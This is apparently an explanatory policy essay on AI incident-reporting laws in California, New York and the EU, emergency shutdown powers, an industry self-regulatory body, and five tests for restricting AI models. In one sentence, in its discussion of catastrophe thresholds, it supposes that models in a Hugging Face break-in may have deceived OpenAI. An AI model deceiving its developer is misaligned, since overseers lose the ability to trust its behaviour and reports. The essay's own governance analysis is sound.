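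California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has an ordinary deadline of 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that New York also requires a report when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California requires one only when an incident has definitely occurred. A similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

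| Rules | In effect from | Ordinary deadline | Must a developer report stolen weights if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2 August 2025 | No fixed number of days; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | Yes, under the code |
| California | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | No |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| Ortega's proposal | Not law | 24 hours | Yes, if the theft weakens a claim in the national security case |

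The last column matters more than the deadlines. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may see its model helping someone build a weapon but never learn what that person did next. The police may find the victims without knowing a model was involved. If the duty to report begins only when harm is confirmed, neither may connect the model to the harm in time.

Both state laws also define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The South Korean attacks caused far less harm than that. The Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't have qualified in California either, unless regulators decided that the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state laws may therefore produce little information about smaller incidents that could warn of a larger one.

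New York's incident reports will state whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and members of the public will be able to report incidents too. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, the state can accept federal reporting standards in place of its own, which could spare companies from reporting incidents twice.

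The public will not see the New York reports because they are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California has a similar exemption. The secrecy is reasonable because a report might describe a weakness that attackers could still use, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the regulator treats a well-connected company more gently than its rivals. From 2027, California must publish an anonymised summary each year, which will help researchers count incidents but not detect favouritism.

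### Emergency laws written in advance

A reporting duty gives officials information but no power to act on it. In *An AI threat looms, and we are not prepared*, Nam, a student who has interviewed AI safety researchers, calls for "prepared legislation on the shelf" that Congress could pass as soon as a crisis made it possible. Nam also wants the government to have the legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system immediately, and to have it before any crisis.

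The Patriot Act's history supports drafting rules before an incident, because the only proposal ready in a crisis may be one that an agency or a company wrote for its own purposes. Drafting early also gives critics time to find faults. And legislators who don't know whose model will cause the next emergency have less opportunity to write a rule that protects a developer they favour.

That last advantage is limited, because legislators already know which companies publish their weights and which are Chinese. They can write a rule that sounds neutral but affects only one group. For example, no developer of open-weight models could comply with a requirement to monitor every user.

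The main objection is that a president or minister will use emergency powers for something else, even when the rules were agreed in advance. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to control such powers. In 2019 President Trump used an emergency declaration to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused most of the money he wanted. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution and they didn't have the two-thirds majorities to override him.

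Officials can also improvise when they have no suitable law, as they did in June with export controls. The choice is therefore partly between a power with limits and an older power poorly suited to the task. A shutdown law could reverse the rule that defeated Congress in 2019 by making an order lapse unless Congress voted to continue it. A president would then need a majority to keep a model offline, instead of opponents needing two-thirds to restore it. Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, so the shutdown power itself should also expire.

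*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post, recommends deciding in advance which powers officials may use and which evidence they will publish. It also recommends that governments contact a foreign counterpart through a technical channel before publicly blaming anyone abroad. A government that has publicly named a culprit may find it hard to back down if the evidence changes.

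### An industry body to set the standards

In July 2026, Kahn and Forlini reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal for a self-regulatory body for frontier AI. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, and it can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

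An industry body could pay enough to hire people who understand the models, and could update its tests faster than a government department can change a regulation. It would be well suited to maintain the scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with other companies after the June shutdown. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar body. He would make participation voluntary at first and mandatory only once the body's safety assessments had proved reliable.

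Sacks's warning about rules that only the leading laboratories can meet applies to this idea. FINRA is partly protected against control by large firms because its board has more public members than industry members, and small firms elect some of the industry's representatives. But FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. If one of them paid 40% of a voluntary body's budget, it could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a test. Compulsory membership would remove that threat, but it would also force companies to submit to tests that might not yet work.

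Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history, once sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. FINRA said it had no authority over the part of his business where he committed the fraud. The SEC did have authority and also missed it, which is a reason not to assume that a government regulator would do better.

In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. AI governance could divide the work similarly. An industry body would test models and publish the results, and a public agency would decide on any ban and defend it in court. Large companies could still influence the tests, but they couldn't use them to shut down a competitor without the agency's agreement.

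### Five tests for a restriction

Whoever makes the decision, a law could require any restriction on an AI model to meet five tests:

1. **Published evidence:** officials publish the reasons for the restriction and enough data for others to check them.
2. **Equal treatment:** domestic and foreign products that pose the same risk face the same rule.
3. **Least restrictive effective means:** no milder measure would give the required protection.
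4. **An expiry date:** the restriction ends unless officials renew it on current evidence.
5. **Independent review:** someone outside the department that imposed the restriction can overturn it.

The World Trade Organization's rulings on food apply much the same ideas as the first three tests. The WHO's health regulations include a version of the fourth. A government whose extra health measures significantly disrupt international travel or trade must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours and review the measures within three months. During COVID-19 many governments closed their borders without reporting their reasons, so the tests would need a court or another body to enforce them.

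Suppose attackers use a foreign open-weight model to break into several water companies, and the government proposes to ban domestic companies from hosting or running the model. Government testers give it and its competitors the same 100 hacking tasks. The foreign model completes 40, and the best domestic open-weight model 38.

Officials could easily publish these scores, since anyone can download both models and repeat the comparison. They would have good reason to withhold the tasks, which might teach attackers something. Secrecy is a greater problem if the case for the ban rests on an intercepted message, because publishing it could expose the source. In that case, officials could show the message to reviewers with security clearance and publish everything else.

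The ban would fail the second test, because a criminal could switch to the domestic model and lose almost nothing. The government might also fear a backdoor in the foreign model. That separate risk could justify different treatment, but officials would need evidence for it beyond the hacking scores.

It would also fail the third test, because the attackers already have copies and would ignore the ban. Nearly all of the burden would fall on lawful users. Requiring water companies to install security updates and replace default passwords would protect them better, whichever model the next attacker used. Officials may have no time to compare these options during an attack. A law could rank the measures beforehand, starting with disconnecting the affected equipment and blocking the attackers' accounts, and ending with withdrawing a model.

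An expiry date is most useful when officials have to act fast on weak evidence. In the earlier illustration, an 18-day shutdown of a closed model cost $500 million, or about $28 million a day. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that the model gives attackers an ability they couldn't get elsewhere. If the order lapses after three days unless tests confirm the danger, its expected cost falls to about $167 million. If the danger is real and the tests are accurate, the model still stays offline for all 18 days. But an expiry date achieves little if officials renew orders out of habit, so each renewal should require a new comparison with other models.

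Independent review is the hardest test to meet when evidence is secret. A special US court reviews requests for foreign intelligence surveillance in secret. For decades its judges usually heard only from the government, and they rejected very few requests. Since 2015 the judges have been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases. A court reviewing AI bans would need such lawyers from the start, with clearance to read the evidence. The need for speed is easier to meet, because an order could take effect at once and go before a judge within a few days.

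The proposed ban fails two of the five tests however well officials handle the other three. A suspension of a few days could pass all five if a closed model completed 80 of the tasks, no other model completed more than 40, and the developer couldn't quickly fix a flaw that let attackers use that ability. The suspension would then take away something attackers couldn't replace. Officials would also need to have been willing to do the same to a developer they liked.
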